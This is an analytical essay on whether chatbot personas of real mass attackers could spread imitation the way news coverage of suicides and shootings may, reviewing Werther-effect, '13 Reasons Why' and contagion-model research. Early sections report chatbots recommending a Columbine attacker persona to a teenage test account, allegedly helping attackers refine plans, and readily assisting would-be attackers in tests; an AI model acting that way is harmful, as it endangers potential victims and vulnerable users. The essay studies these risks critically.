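# Whether AI personas of attackers could spread imitation the way media coverage does

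## The question and the terms it needs

An attacker persona is a chatbot set up to speak as a real person who carried out, or is accused of, a mass killing or similar attack. These personas appear on character platforms, where users create, share and talk to chatbot characters. Character.AI is the best known of these platforms. *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* (2024), an article from the technology news site Futurism, reports that Character.AI's homepage recommended one such persona to a test account with a stated age of 14. The persona was of one of the two students who attacked Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999. Its profile named the massacre, and users had already held more than 157,000 chats with it. The maker of another persona of the same attacker advertised "empathetic support" for people with depression and anxiety. Character.AI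 has since moved to limit long conversations for minors, but in March 2026 Futurism could still find personas of school attackers there with a keyword search.

Critics fear that these characters could inspire copycats, as many people believe news coverage of killings does. Peter Langman, a psychologist who manages a research database on mass shootings, told Futurism that he did not think talking to a chatbot would cause anyone to attack. But for someone already heading towards violence, he said, "it may lower the threshold, or remove some barriers". Assessing that claim depends partly on what research on news coverage has established, and partly on how far a chatbot works like a news story.

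### How an attacker persona works

A large language model generates each character's replies. It is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this prediction as a conditional probability, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the context, or all the text available to the model, and wₙ₊₁ is the next piece. The software draws one piece from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats until the reply is complete.

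The platform can turn the model into a character using only a preamble, which it places before the conversation and normally hides from the user. The preamble sets a scene and describes a part, as a play script does. The most likely continuation is then something that a person of that description might say. Each user message and model reply goes at the end of the context, so the next reply depends on both the description and the conversation so far.

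On Character.AI, users write the description. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, list its parts: a short description used as a subtitle, a greeting that opens the chat, a long description of up to 500 characters, and a "definition" of up to 32,000. These parts and the name all act as prompts that steer the model, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the service. Most makers write very little; only 33% of the chatbots Lee and Joseph collected had a long description, and 4% had a definition.

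If attacker personas are anything like the rest, then, much of what they say comes from the model's training text and not from their makers. Shanahan and colleagues count biographies, interview transcripts and newspaper articles, along with novels and screenplays, among the material that supplies a model with parts to play. For a notorious attacker this presumably includes the news coverage itself. (The percentages cover characters of every kind, and fans of a particular killer may well write more than the average maker does.)

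The part the model plays also changes during a conversation, as what has been said soon outweighs a brief initial description. A user can steer the character, knowingly or not, into a role its maker never intended. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because the model had never settled on one. Similarly, an attacker persona has no settled attitude to the attack, so the same profile may give one user a remorseful character and another a boastful one. Commercial services train their models further to avoid harmful replies, which narrows the range of possible characters but doesn't fix a single one.

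### Assistants, recruiters and fan fiction

Much of the public alarm about chatbots and mass violence concerns general assistants, such as ChatGPT, that are not playing a character. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, cites a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot before a school attack in May 2025. It also cites a lawsuit over the February 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in which the family of a wounded child alleges that ChatGPT gave the attacker guidance. Only a few such attacks have occurred, but Mother Jones (2026) reports that threat assessment specialists, who judge whether a person is moving towards violence, are seeing more high-risk cases that involve chatbots. The complaint in these cases is about help with a plan, and it would apply equally to a chatbot with no personality.

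A persona can also give that kind of help. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested how mainstream chatbots respond to would-be attackers, and Character.AI performed worst, Futurism reported. But the test measured how readily the chatbots assisted, so its results don't show whether talking to a persona of an earlier killer affects the user.

Officials have worried more about chatbots that extremists build to win converts to a cause. In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, calls radicalisation by chatbot the most difficult of the AI problems under review. The Independent reported that Hall had also posed as an ordinary user on Character.AI and talked to a chatbot whose profile presented it as a senior leader of Islamic State.

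Most attacker personas don't seem to promote an ideology. Allen (2025), in *You Talkin' to Me?*, treats them as a separate phenomenon that arises from curiosity or fandom. Graphika's *Character Flaws*, a survey of five character platforms in early 2025, found that characters based on historical extremists tended to repeat their ideology, whereas most of those based on mass shooters appeared to exist for erotic role-play, with the attack as backstory. Graphika links the mass shooter characters to the True Crime Community, an online fandom devoted to killers, most of whose members never commit violence.

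In that sense, an attacker persona is another piece of fan fiction, but it differs in who writes it. On Character.AI, as Lee and Joseph describe it, one user sets up a story that another user and the model then construct together. A moderator can read the whole of a written story, which is the same for every reader, but nobody, including a persona's maker, can read in advance what it will write to its next user. Allen draws a similar contrast with films and novels, while admitting that it is crude: a film stays the same, but a chatbot's replies can drift towards the user's own preoccupations and affirm them.

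Futurism also found role-play scenarios set in school shootings and characters that spoke as murdered children. Neither is an attacker persona. The objection to impersonating a murdered child is that it is indecent towards the family, and this holds even if it never leads to imitation.

### Imitation, contagion and clustering

Writers on copycat violence often use "imitation", "contagion" and "clustering" interchangeably. Imitation occurs when knowledge of one person's act shapes a later act by someone else. Contagion occurs when acts of one kind, or news of them, make further acts of that kind more frequent. Clustering means that events fall closer together in time than expected by chance, whatever the cause.

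Suppose that a mill closes, and within a month three of its former workers, who do not know one another and have not heard about the other fires, each set fire to a company building. The fires cluster because the closure led to all three, not because one led to another. Nine years later, a man in a different country reads about one of the fires and burns down his employer's office on its anniversary. He has imitated the earlier arsonist, but no analysis of timing would detect this.

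Specialists also conflate the terms. *Suicide Contagion* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 340 publications, mostly on suicide. About a fifth used "contagion" to mean a cluster, and another 11% gave no clear definition. Using the word for a cluster makes the reasoning circular, because the closeness of the deaths is taken as proof that they spread, and the spread is then used to explain the closeness. Some studies in the review attributed clusters to other causes, such as a badly managed institution or unusual economic conditions. A cluster can also arise because like-minded people had already sought each other out, which Cheng and colleagues call affiliation. An online fandom is an obvious place to expect this.

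Some researchers prefer "imitation" to "contagion" in all contexts. The 2018 review *Suicide and Youth* explains that "contagion" likens people to patients who have caught a disease and leaves out their capacity to decide. But the word has a precise meaning when applied to rates. In *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015) model contagion as a temporary rise in the chance of a similar event, with the rise decaying exponentially.

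Imitation doesn't necessarily increase the number of attacks, either. The man who burned the office may have decided to harm his employer long before he read about the mill, and taken only the idea of the date from the story. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *When severe violence becomes a script*, adopts the criminologist Ray Surette's view that media models of crime are more often "rudders", which shape the form of a crime, than "triggers", which motivate it. An attack can therefore closely copy an earlier one even if it would have happened anyway.

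### The argument in four premises

The case against attacker personas that leans on research into news coverage runs like this:

1. Coverage of attacks causes further attacks.
2. It does so through identifiable mechanisms.
3. Attacker personas carry those mechanisms with enough force to matter.
4. Restricting the personas would reduce the harm at acceptable cost.

Someone could reject the claim about media coverage and still fear the personas, since a chatbot that answers might do harm in ways a newspaper cannot. That fear would need its own evidence, because studies of the news would not support it.

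To show that coverage causes attacks, researchers need evidence about rates. A cluster of attacks is not enough, as the mill fires illustrate. Attacks would have to rise more after heavy coverage than after light coverage, and researchers would have to separate the effect of the coverage from that of the attack itself, because the worst attacks also attract the most attention. A contagion model like that of Towers and colleagues does not separate the two, because in it the earlier attack raises the risk with or without the news. Case histories cannot supply the missing evidence. Mohiyeddini points out that a time series tests whether the rate moved, while a case study tests whether one offender influenced another, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. Mohiyeddini, whose subject is the killing of children by mothers with psychosis, treats the research on suicide only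 as an analogy, because the act, the exposure and the people all differ. Applying that research to mass shootings requires the same caution.

Evidence about mechanisms has to come from closer to the individual. One possible mechanism is the desire for fame. The 2025 paper *Towards a Functional Account of Mass-Shooting* proposes that a person who craves attention can learn from the media that a mass shooting is almost certain to bring it. If so, coverage that dwells on the attacker should do more harm than equally heavy coverage that does not, and researchers can look for that difference. Another possible mechanism is a loss of restraint. In the psychologist Ladd Wheeler's 1966 theory, as Cheng and colleagues summarise it, a person who is inclined to do something but holds back loses that restraint after seeing someone else do it unpunished. Langman's remark about a lowered threshold is close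 to this. It matters which account is right because a promise of fame seems to need a public, whereas a loosening of restraint might need only one approving voice.

Resemblance between two acts is poor evidence for any mechanism linking them. At the 2002 trial of a Texas mother who had killed her five children, the prosecution's expert testified that a television drama had recently shown a similar killing that ended in an acquittal, and the prosecution suggested that she had modeled her act on it. No such episode existed, and an appeals court reversed the conviction in 2005. Mohiyeddini uses the case to argue for a stricter standard. Dated records, such as messages or searches, should show a change after the person encountered the story. The change should involve details particular to that story, and the person's earlier state should not readily explain it.

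That standard matters even more for the claim that the mechanisms operate through attacker personas, because users choose their personas. A person already drawn to violence may look for a character that matches, so heavy use of a persona before an attack would be expected even if the persona had no effect. Chat logs could help if they showed that a justification for violence appeared in the user's own messages only after the character had offered it. Researchers would also need to compare users who carried out attacks with equally troubled people who talked to the same characters but harmed nobody. Experiments can measure shifts in attitude or in identification, which means seeing oneself in another person and taking on that person's viewpoint or goals, but they cannot ethically measure attacks.

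Judging whether the effect has "enough force to matter" also requires numbers. The base rate of mass attacks, meaning how common they are in the whole population before considering any warning signs, is so low that almost no user of an attacker persona will ever commit one. A real effect could be too small to show up in national counts. Allen does not think these chatbots lead directly to violence, but judges that a chatbot is far more likely than a film to push an unstable person towards it. That judgement is based on an analogy and a handful of cases, most of them involving assistants or companion chatbots that did not speak as killers.

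Evidence about restriction has to come from what people do after a platform removes a character. They might lose interest, rebuild it or find it elsewhere. Character.AI's record so far does little to show which. After the 2024 inquiry, the company deactivated the personas that Futurism had flagged but left up others by the same maker. Forbes' *Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots* (2025) described the problem characters as removed, but in March 2026 Futurism found a single account with 24 characters based on real killers. Studying the deletion of a few characters after a complaint would not reveal the effects of a sustained ban.

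The harm a restriction would do is harder to count. The maker of many of the personas in the 2024 inquiry claimed "educational and historical purposes", which the reporters doubted because the characters were cast as siblings and best friends. A history teacher or a novelist could make the same claim honestly, and whoever enforced a rule would have to tell the difference. How much harm is acceptable also depends on the restriction. Deleting a hobbyist's character harms its maker far less than a criminal conviction would, so evidence too weak to support a new offence might still be enough for a platform rule.

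## Media coverage and suicide

Researchers have tested media imitation far more thoroughly for suicide than for any kind of killing. The Werther effect is a rise in suicides after the media publicise or portray one. It is named after the hero of Goethe's 1774 novel, who takes his own life. Contemporaries believed young readers were copying him, and authorities in Italy, Leipzig and Copenhagen banned the book, though nobody established at the time that the imitation was real. The sociologist Émile Durkheim later argued that suggestion could affect only a few people close to the dead person, and that it only hastened deaths that would have happened anyway. Most specialists agreed with him until the 1970s.

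### Counting deaths before and after a story

The American sociologist David Phillips coined the term "Werther effect" for imitative suicide and ran the first systematic national test of it. In *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide*, Phillips (1974) reported that suicides in the United States and Britain rose immediately after newspapers publicised a suicide, and rose more when the story got more publicity.

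Phillips listed the suicides that reached the front page of the New York Times between 1947 and 1967. For each one he compared the national count for that month with the count he would have expected without the story, which he took to be the average of the same month in the years before and after. A Ku Klux Klan leader, for example, died at the start of November 1965. The country recorded 1,639 suicides in November 1964 and 1,665 in November 1966, so:

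expected = (1,639 + 1,665) / 2 = 1,652

The actual count was 1,710, 58 more than expected. Using the same calendar month removes seasonal variation, and averaging the years on either side removes any steady trend. If a story appeared after the 23rd of the month, Phillips looked at the following month instead.

Suicides exceeded the expected number in 26 of 33 such comparisons. If the stories made no difference, rises and falls would be equally likely, and the probability of 26 or more rises would be 0.00066. The excess averaged 58 deaths per story over the month of the story and the following month.

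Phillips then considered other explanations for the rise. Grief did not seem to account for it, because suicides did not reliably increase after the deaths of eight US presidents, who were far better known than most people on the list. If some social change had caused both the famous death and the others, the increase should have started before the story, but the month before showed no excess. Phillips also found no sign that coroners were relabelling accidents and murders as suicides. Against Durkheim, he noted that the count did not dip in the following months, as it would have if the stories had only brought deaths forward by a few weeks. He could not rule out that the stories had brought some deaths forward by years.

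The evidence that suicides increase with the amount of publicity rests on few stories. The average number of excess suicides rose from 25, for stories that never made the front page of the New York Daily News, to 198 for the one story that stayed there for four days, which was about a film star's death. Only five of the 35 stories stayed on the front page for more than one day.

Monthly counts also can't separate the effects of two stories in the same month. A second front-page suicide occurred in the same month as the Klan leader's, so Phillips could only split the 58 extra deaths between them. In *Imitative Suicides*, Bollen and Phillips (1982) used daily counts and television news instead. They found that suicides rose after the stories but not before, and that the rise probably lasted no more than ten days.

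Later work cast doubt on these early results. The psychologist James Hittner reanalysed data from two of the classic papers using a different outcome measure and found only partial support for a Werther effect. Phillips had also reported that suicides in television soap operas led to real ones, but Kessler and Stipp (1984), in *The Impact of Fictional Television Suicide Stories on US Fatalities*, showed that he had taken the dates of the fictional suicides from newspaper summaries and got eight of 13 wrong. The association disappeared when they used more accurate dates.

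The evidence on television news is also mixed. *Clustering of teenage suicides after television news stories about suicide* (1986) counted 1,666 teenage suicides in the week after 38 national broadcasts in the 1970s, about 7% more than the 1,555 expected. *Clustering teenage suicides after television news stories about suicides* (Kessler, Downey and Milavsky, 1988) extended the period to 1984 and found no association overall. In the last four years of that period, teenage suicides fell after such broadcasts.

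Even a flawless version of this design counts deaths in a population without recording who saw the story. *Suicide and the news and information media* (Pirkis, 2018) sets out criteria for judging whether the link is causal. Daily counts can test temporality, meaning that the coverage comes before the deaths. Another criterion, specificity, requires that most of those who died had been exposed to the coverage, which no national count can test. The design can support the claim that coverage raised the suicide rate, but it cannot identify anyone who would otherwise have lived.

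### The pooled evidence on news

Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues (2020) combined the results of this literature in a BMJ meta-analysis, *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*. From 8,823 search results, they read 143 papers in full and kept 31. Each study had to compare deaths by suicide in the whole population before and after non-fictional media reports, over no more than two months. They set the two-month limit because later changes may have causes other than imitation. They excluded case studies, data from before the end of the Second World War and repeat analyses of the same deaths. They also excluded studies of newly emerging methods, so their results provide little evidence about coverage that introduces an unfamiliar method.

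The review rated each of its 31 studies for risk of bias, based mainly on how well the study had allowed for trends, seasons and other possible causes. None was rated low-risk. The main results come from the 20 at moderate risk. Phillips's 1974 study was among the 11 at serious risk.

| Type of coverage | Outcome | Studies | Median follow-up | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity suicide | All suicides | 14 | 28 days | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) |
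| Celebrity suicide, method reported | Suicides by the same method | 11 | 28 days | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) |
| General reporting, per extra article | All suicides | 5 | 1 day | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) |

A rate ratio of 1.13 means suicides were 13% above the expected level after a celebrity's death, with a plausible range of 8% to 18%. Deaths by the method the celebrity used rose by 30%.

What this means in numbers of people depends on the baseline. About 48,000 people a year die by suicide in the United States, according to *Popular media as a double-edged sword*, which works out at about 3,680 in 28 days. A 13% increase would add about 480 deaths, and the range of 8% to 18% gives 295 to 660. That is a great many deaths from one news event. It is also roughly one death for every 700,000 residents, and about one in nine of all the suicides in those four weeks, with nothing in the statistics to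 show which ones. (The pooled figure mixes countries and celebrities of very different fame, so this is an illustration and not a forecast.)

Results from the 14 celebrity studies varied much more than chance would explain. I², the usual measure of this variation, was 83.5%, where 75% already counts as high. Estimates ranged from a 5% rise to a 134% rise. The type of celebrity explained part of the variation. The average rise was 17% in studies of entertainers and 8% in studies of other celebrities, some of whom were regional politicians most people would not have recognised.

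There are also signs that studies with null results went unpublished, which would inflate the average. The estimated rise fell to 10% when Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues added the studies at serious risk of bias, and also when they kept only one of three studies about the same American actor. A figure near 10% is probably safer. The 30% result for methods held up better, with no clear sign of missing studies.

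The estimate in the third row of the table is for one additional article. Its interval includes no effect, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues conclude that general reporting doesn't appear to be associated with suicide. But if the true increase were 0.2% per article, 60 extra articles would compound to a rise of about 13%, so the result doesn't establish that a burst of coverage is harmless. Four of the five studies came from Taiwan or Hong Kong, and all five combined harmful stories with neutral and perhaps helpful ones.

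The review offers three mechanisms for the increases: readers may identify with the person who died, come to see suicide as an acceptable way of coping, or learn of a method. The larger rise after entertainers' deaths fits the first, and the 30% result fits the third. The evidence fits imitation well, but it is strongest for a narrow kind of story, about the death of someone famous and widely liked.

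### Fiction and "13 Reasons Why"

An attacker persona falls between news and fiction because it depicts a real person but invents what that person says. The evidence on drama is therefore at least as relevant as the evidence on news reporting, but the evidence on drama is much weaker.

*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found 12 usable studies, six that counted suicides and six that counted attempts. Only two of the six studies of suicides had a risk of bias as low as moderate. Together, these two gave a rise of 18%, with an interval of 9% to 27%. Both examined the Netflix series "13 Reasons Why", one in the United States and one in Canada, so the pooled figure is an estimate for a single series. Members of the review team had led both studies.

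The four weaker studies, all of older television, mostly found no effect. When the reviewers included them, the estimated rise in suicides stayed at 18%, but the interval widened to between 0% and 40%. For suicide attempts, the two better studies gave an estimated rise of 33%, with an interval wide enough to include a fall. An earlier meta-analysis by the psychologist Christopher Ferguson had found no effect of fiction. The 2021 reviewers objected that it had mixed laboratory experiments with population studies, and deaths with outcomes such as symptoms of depression.

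At the end of March 2017, Netflix released the first season of "13 Reasons Why", a series about a 17-year-old girl's suicide and the classmates she blames for it. Mental health organisations objected that it presented seeking help as futile and implied that a suicide could benefit other people. Netflix later removed the scene of the death.

Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues compared monthly suicide rates in the United States before and after the release of *13 Reasons Why*. Among 10- to 17-year-olds, the April rate was 28.9% higher than expected from the trend and the season, the medical news site Healio (2019) reported, and the team estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. Rates for adults did not change significantly, and neither did homicides, which the team used as a control. But the rate stood out in April, June and December, according to *Release of “13 Reasons Why” associated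 with increase in youth suicide rates*, a statement from the US National Institute of Mental Health, and a short burst of imitation would not produce that pattern. The increase was also confined to boys, although the team had expected girls to be affected most.

A second study, *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States* (Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues, 2019), found an increase in suicides only among 10- to 19-year-olds, with signs of a larger increase among girls. The researchers used April to June as the exposure period because people were discussing the series on Twitter then. They considered the findings consistent with contagion but urged caution.

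Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide*, argued that Bridge's team had mistaken a long-term rise for an effect of the series. Suicides among young men aged 15 to 19 had risen by 20% between 2016 and 2017, but the team's forecasting method had predicted a roughly flat trend. After removing the long-term rise, Romer still found an excess among boys in April, but he found one just as large in March, when almost nobody could have watched the series. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April, which could have been due to chance.

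Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Comment*, replied that Romer had reproduced their main result, the April rise among boys. They pointed out that Netflix had been showing trailers to young people throughout March, that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, and that their own models had accounted for the trend. They added that Romer's model did not account for seasonal effects.

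In *Reanalysis of the effects of “13 Reasons Why”*, Romer (2020) found the series' trailers an implausible cause. The advertising would have had to do as much harm as the series itself, and there was little sign that it had. Google searches about suicide did not increase noticeably until April, and traffic to a crisis text line fell soon after the release.

Romer is more convincing about March. The trailers seem to have acted a month early, a claim that needs independent support, and the only support is that Netflix showed them. But his criticism doesn't account for the April excess, and it applies less to the 2021 meta-analysis, which recalculated both of its main studies with a separate term for the month before release. Weekly counts could show whether the March deaths came early in the month or continued without a break into April, but neither side had them. *Towards the Influence of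 Media on Suicidality*, a systematic review of research on the series, notes that a few original studies have been cited repeatedly, which may make the evidence look more extensive than it is.

The before-and-after design needs a date on which exposure begins. A soap opera had one, but people can watch a streamed series at any time, and Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues warn that this may hide part of its effect. The problem would be worse for a chatbot with an attacker persona, which has no premiere and whose users arrive one at a time over months. Even a large effect on those users would produce no measurable step in a national time series.

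### Stories that may prevent suicide

Some coverage may reduce the risk of suicide. Researchers use the term "Papageno effect" for a decline in suicides or suicidal thoughts after stories of people who came through a crisis. The name comes from a character in Mozart's opera *The Magic Flute* who is about to end his life when three boys remind him of an alternative.

Experiments can test for such an effect because the researchers decide who sees what. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues cite evidence on stories of coping that includes a randomised online trial with people who had recently considered or attempted suicide, and a laboratory study of films. They conclude that such stories may reduce suicidal thinking. A reduction in suicidal thinking may not mean fewer deaths, but these studies come closer to isolating the effect of a story than any national count does.

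The same programme might also help some viewers and harm others. Romer and colleagues surveyed young Americans before and after the second season of "13 Reasons Why". Some vulnerable viewers who finished the season were less suicidal afterwards than people who had not watched it, while vulnerable viewers who stopped partway did worse. Viewers chose whether to continue, so distress may have led them to stop watching rather than resulted from stopping.

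Romer uses this finding to suggest that help and harm may have partly cancelled out among girls in the first season, leaving little change in the total. Bridge's team answered that the data contained no statistical evidence of a protective effect, and they were right. Almost any null result could be explained by a hidden benefit, so the benefit needs to be measured directly. The possibility still matters for attacker personas because their attitude to the attack can vary from user to user, so an average over all users could show no harm even if some of them were getting worse.

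### From suicide to killing

The findings on suicide apply to mass killing only if publicity affects the two acts in similar ways, and there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

In one American survey that the BMJ review cites, 9.4 million adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year and 2.7 million had made a plan. News of a celebrity's suicide therefore reaches millions of people who are already thinking about it, and the national rate can rise even if very few of them act. The 480 additional deaths in the earlier example would be about one in 20,000 of those who had considered it. Nobody has identified a comparable number of people seriously considering a massacre.

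Suicide and mass killing also differ in motive. A person in despair may come to see suicide as a way to end suffering after reading the news, or learn that someone they admire chose it. Mass killing requires a wish to harm other people, which reading about an attack seems unlikely to create in someone who is merely unhappy. Some attackers also intend to die, and some findings about suicide may apply to them. But the suicide research does not cover the victims of an attack or what leads a person to want to kill them.

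The research also suggests that the effect depends on how the audience regards the person in the story. According to the 2021 review, the suicide rate doesn't rise after the suicide of a famous person whom the public sees as a villain. If the same holds for killing, coverage of a hated attacker should inspire few people. Phillips's early results don't fit this pattern well, because many of the people on his list were obscure until they died and a good number had been in trouble with the law. A few members of the True Crime Community may also sympathize with an attacker the public hates, and a national average wouldn't reveal their behaviour.

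Timing is another obstacle. The Werther effect appears within days or weeks, and most studies cover only one or two months. A mass attack can take much longer to prepare. The Finnish school attack, for example, followed months of planning. If a news story had prompted that plan, a study with a 28-day window would have missed the attack.

The rarity of mass killing makes even a real effect hard to detect. Suppose that a country has 26 mass killings a year, or two in an average 28-day window. If coverage raised the rate by 13%, it would add one killing for about every four windows. Counts of rare, independent events typically vary by about the square root of their expected number, N. For the increase to stand out at twice that random variation, the windows studied would need to contain enough expected killings that

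0.13 × N = 2 × √N, which gives N ≈ 237.

At two killings per window, that is about 118 windows, or nine years of them laid end to end, with no quiet periods left for comparison. For suicide, a single window is enough. The expected 3,680 deaths would vary by about 61 through chance alone, and the extra 480 is nearly eight times as large. (Real suicide counts fluctuate more than this simple model allows, but the contrast is too great for that to matter.)

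A handful of windows might be enough to reveal a doubling of the rate. Researchers can therefore use national counts of mass killings to detect a very large contagion effect, but they would probably miss one the size of the effect found for suicide.

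## Whether mass shootings cluster after one another

Mass shootings sometimes come in quick succession. In 2019 an attacker killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, and a day later another killed nine in Dayton, Ohio. In May 2022 the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, came less than two weeks after ten people died in an attack in Buffalo, New York. The Trace (2023), a news site that covers gun violence, found no apparent direct link between the shootings in either pair.

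Some mass shootings would occur close together by chance alone. *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States* (Diouane and Silver, 2026) counts 123 public mass shootings between 2000 and September 2024, or one every 73 days on average. It defines these as shootings that kill at least four people in a public place and do not arise from gangs, drugs or other underlying crime. If the dates were random, one or two of these shootings would have come within a day of another, and about 23 pairs would have fallen within two weeks of each other. To show contagion, the data would need to contain more close pairs than that.

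### A baseline and a temporary rise

The best-known evidence of such an excess comes from the 2015 study by Towers and colleagues. They did not compare a few chosen windows of time, as the suicide researchers had, but fitted a model to the date of every event. Statisticians call this kind of model self-exciting, because each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, much as an earthquake raises the rate of aftershocks. The expected number of events on day t is

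N(t) = N₀(t) + S × Σ P(t, tᵢ)

N₀(t) is the baseline, the number expected on that day without any contagion. The sum runs over all earlier events, with tᵢ the day of event i. S is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers, and P(t, tᵢ) is the share of that triggering which falls on day t:

P(t, tᵢ) = e^(−(t − tᵢ − 1)/T) − e^(−(t − tᵢ)/T)

T is the average number of days between an event and one that it triggers. The shares are largest on the first day, shrink by the same proportion each day after that, and add up to one.

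In the model that best fit mass killings with firearms, each killing triggers an average of 0.30 more (S), after an average delay of 13.2 days (T). The probability that a triggered killing happens within a day (P) is 1 − e^(−1/13.2), or 0.073, so each killing adds 0.30 × 0.073 = 0.022 expected killings the next day. There were 176 of these killings in eight years, or about 0.060 a day, of which roughly 0.042 would be baseline. The chance of another one the next day therefore rises from about 4% to about 6%. By the fourteenth day, the increase is less than one percentage point. The 13 days that news reports often give as the length of the contagion is an average. In the model, more than a third of triggered killings come later.

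The baseline was a running average of the data. Towers and colleagues adjusted it for day of the week and season where these made a difference, since mass killings are more common on Saturdays and school shootings between September and April. They then found the values of S and T that made the actual dates most probable, and tested whether the model with these values fitted the data significantly better than the baseline alone.

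| Events | Number | Further events triggered by each (95% interval) | Average delay | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms, 2006–2013 | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13 days | 0.002 |
| Mass killings without firearms, 2006–2013 | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 12 days | 0.037 |
| School shootings, 1998–2013 | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 13 days | below 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with at most three deaths, 2005–2013 | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 days | 0.18 |

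The mass killings, each with at least four dead, came from a list compiled by USA Today. The school shootings and the mass shootings with fewer deaths came from the Brady Campaign, which lobbies for gun control. Most of the school shootings killed far fewer people than Columbine. They killed one person on average, and only six of the 188 were also on the list of mass killings.

A triggered event can trigger others in turn. At 0.30 each, one killing leads to 0.30 more, those lead to 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09, and so on:

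1 + 0.30 + 0.30² + 0.30³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.43

Each killing that arises independently leads to about 1.43 in all, counting itself. A hundred of them would therefore become 143, and the 43 extra are 30% of the total, which is why Towers told The Trace that contagion accounted for 20 to 30 percent of events. For school shootings, the total is 1.28 per independent shooting. These estimates have wide uncertainty. The interval for firearm killings runs from 0.12 to 0.56, which gives totals from 1.14 to 2.27, and the average delay could be anywhere from four to 47 days.

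### From timing to the news

Towers and colleagues began with the idea that news coverage spreads these attacks, and two of their results seemed to fit it. First, killings close together in time were no closer geographically than others, whereas a local feud or a story in a local paper should have produced killings near each other. Second, they found significant contagion in mass killings and school shootings but not in shootings with three or fewer deaths, which happen so often that each one is less of a sensation. Security Magazine quoted the researchers comparing national news to a "vector", the carrier that passes on a disease.

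The inference is indirect because the researchers didn't measure any coverage. The contrast between the data sets is also weaker than it sounds. The estimate for the lesser shootings was 0.28, almost the same as the 0.30 for firearm killings, but its interval was wider and reached zero. That makes the estimate less certain, but it doesn't show that the lesser shootings were less contagious. The two intervals overlap almost completely, so a direct test would have found no difference between the estimates.

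The lack of a geographical pattern is consistent with news coverage causing the clustering, but it is equally consistent with any other nationwide influence. James Alan Fox, a criminologist at Northeastern University, told The Trace that economic conditions could cause shootings to cluster. Most mass killings also receive little national attention, because many take place in private homes and the victims are often the killer's own family. If a sample made up largely of such cases shows contagion, news coverage does not easily explain it. Towers and colleagues wrote that their analysis tested for contagion "by whatever means".

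### Studies that found no contagion

King and Jacobson (2017), in *Random Acts of Violence?*, examined 323 mass killings between January 2006 and October 2016 and concluded that they were spread evenly over the period. That says little about contagion, since a decade of small bursts can look even from a distance. Their other result is more relevant. When they separated the killings by type, such as family killings and public ones, each type appeared to be "memoryless", meaning that the wait for the next killing doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was. In symbols, if W is the wait,

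P(W > s + t, given W > s) = P(W > t)

Contagion would break this rule by making another killing more likely just after the last. But dividing the killings by type leaves fewer in each group, which makes a modest departure from the rule harder to detect. Dividing them also misses any killing of one type that prompts a killing of another.

In *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*, Lankford and Tomek studied the same 232 killings as Towers's team. They generated 500 sets of 232 random dates over the same period and compared the clusters in those sets with the real ones. They also compared killings that had drawn different amounts of public attention. Neither comparison gave evidence of short-term contagion.

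Two teams drew opposite conclusions from the same data. In *Detecting the contagion effect in mass killings*, Towers, Mubayi and Castillo-Chavez (2018) attributed the disagreement to how Lankford and Tomek had counted the killings. One of Lankford and Tomek's main tests was the share of killings that fell within 14 days of the previous one. Random timing predicts 69%, and the contagion model predicts 71%. The predictions are close because the contagion model has a surplus of killings in the first few days and a shortage after about a week, which nearly cancel out by day 14. The actual share was 71%, but with so few events the test couldn't have distinguished between the two predictions.

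When Towers and colleagues compared the gaps between killings day by day, the contagion model fitted better than random timing, scoring 261 against 272 on the Akaike information criterion. Lower scores are better on this measure, and extra parameters raise the score. They then applied both models, as fitted to the old data, to 102 killings from 2014 to October 2017, and the contagion model again had the lower score, 313 against 325.

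The reply is right about the 14-day test, and a prediction that holds on new data deserves some weight. But the random-timing model assumed a constant rate, while the contagion model had a baseline that could move, so some of the contagion model's advantage may come from the baseline. The 2015 test was fairer in this respect because both models had the same moving baseline. The reply also doesn't rebut the comparison by public attention. If news coverage carries the contagion, the killings that attracted the most attention should have been followed by the most further killings, but Lankford and Tomek didn't find this.

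Even if attacks do rise in the first few days after a news story, the news may only have hastened them, as Durkheim argued about suicide. Mass attacks can take months to prepare, so someone who attacks three days after a story had probably been planning to already. A self-exciting model counts a hastened attack as a triggered one.

Fox and four co-authors did measure news coverage, in a 2021 study described by The Trace. They counted stories in more than a dozen major newspapers, several television news programmes and the Associated Press wire, and analysed public mass shootings separately from the kinds that rarely make national news. Their model allowed shootings and news stories each to raise the rate of the other. Public shootings produced large spikes in coverage, especially in the first three days. The spikes did not lead to more shootings, nor did shootings noticeably raise the rate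 of further shootings.

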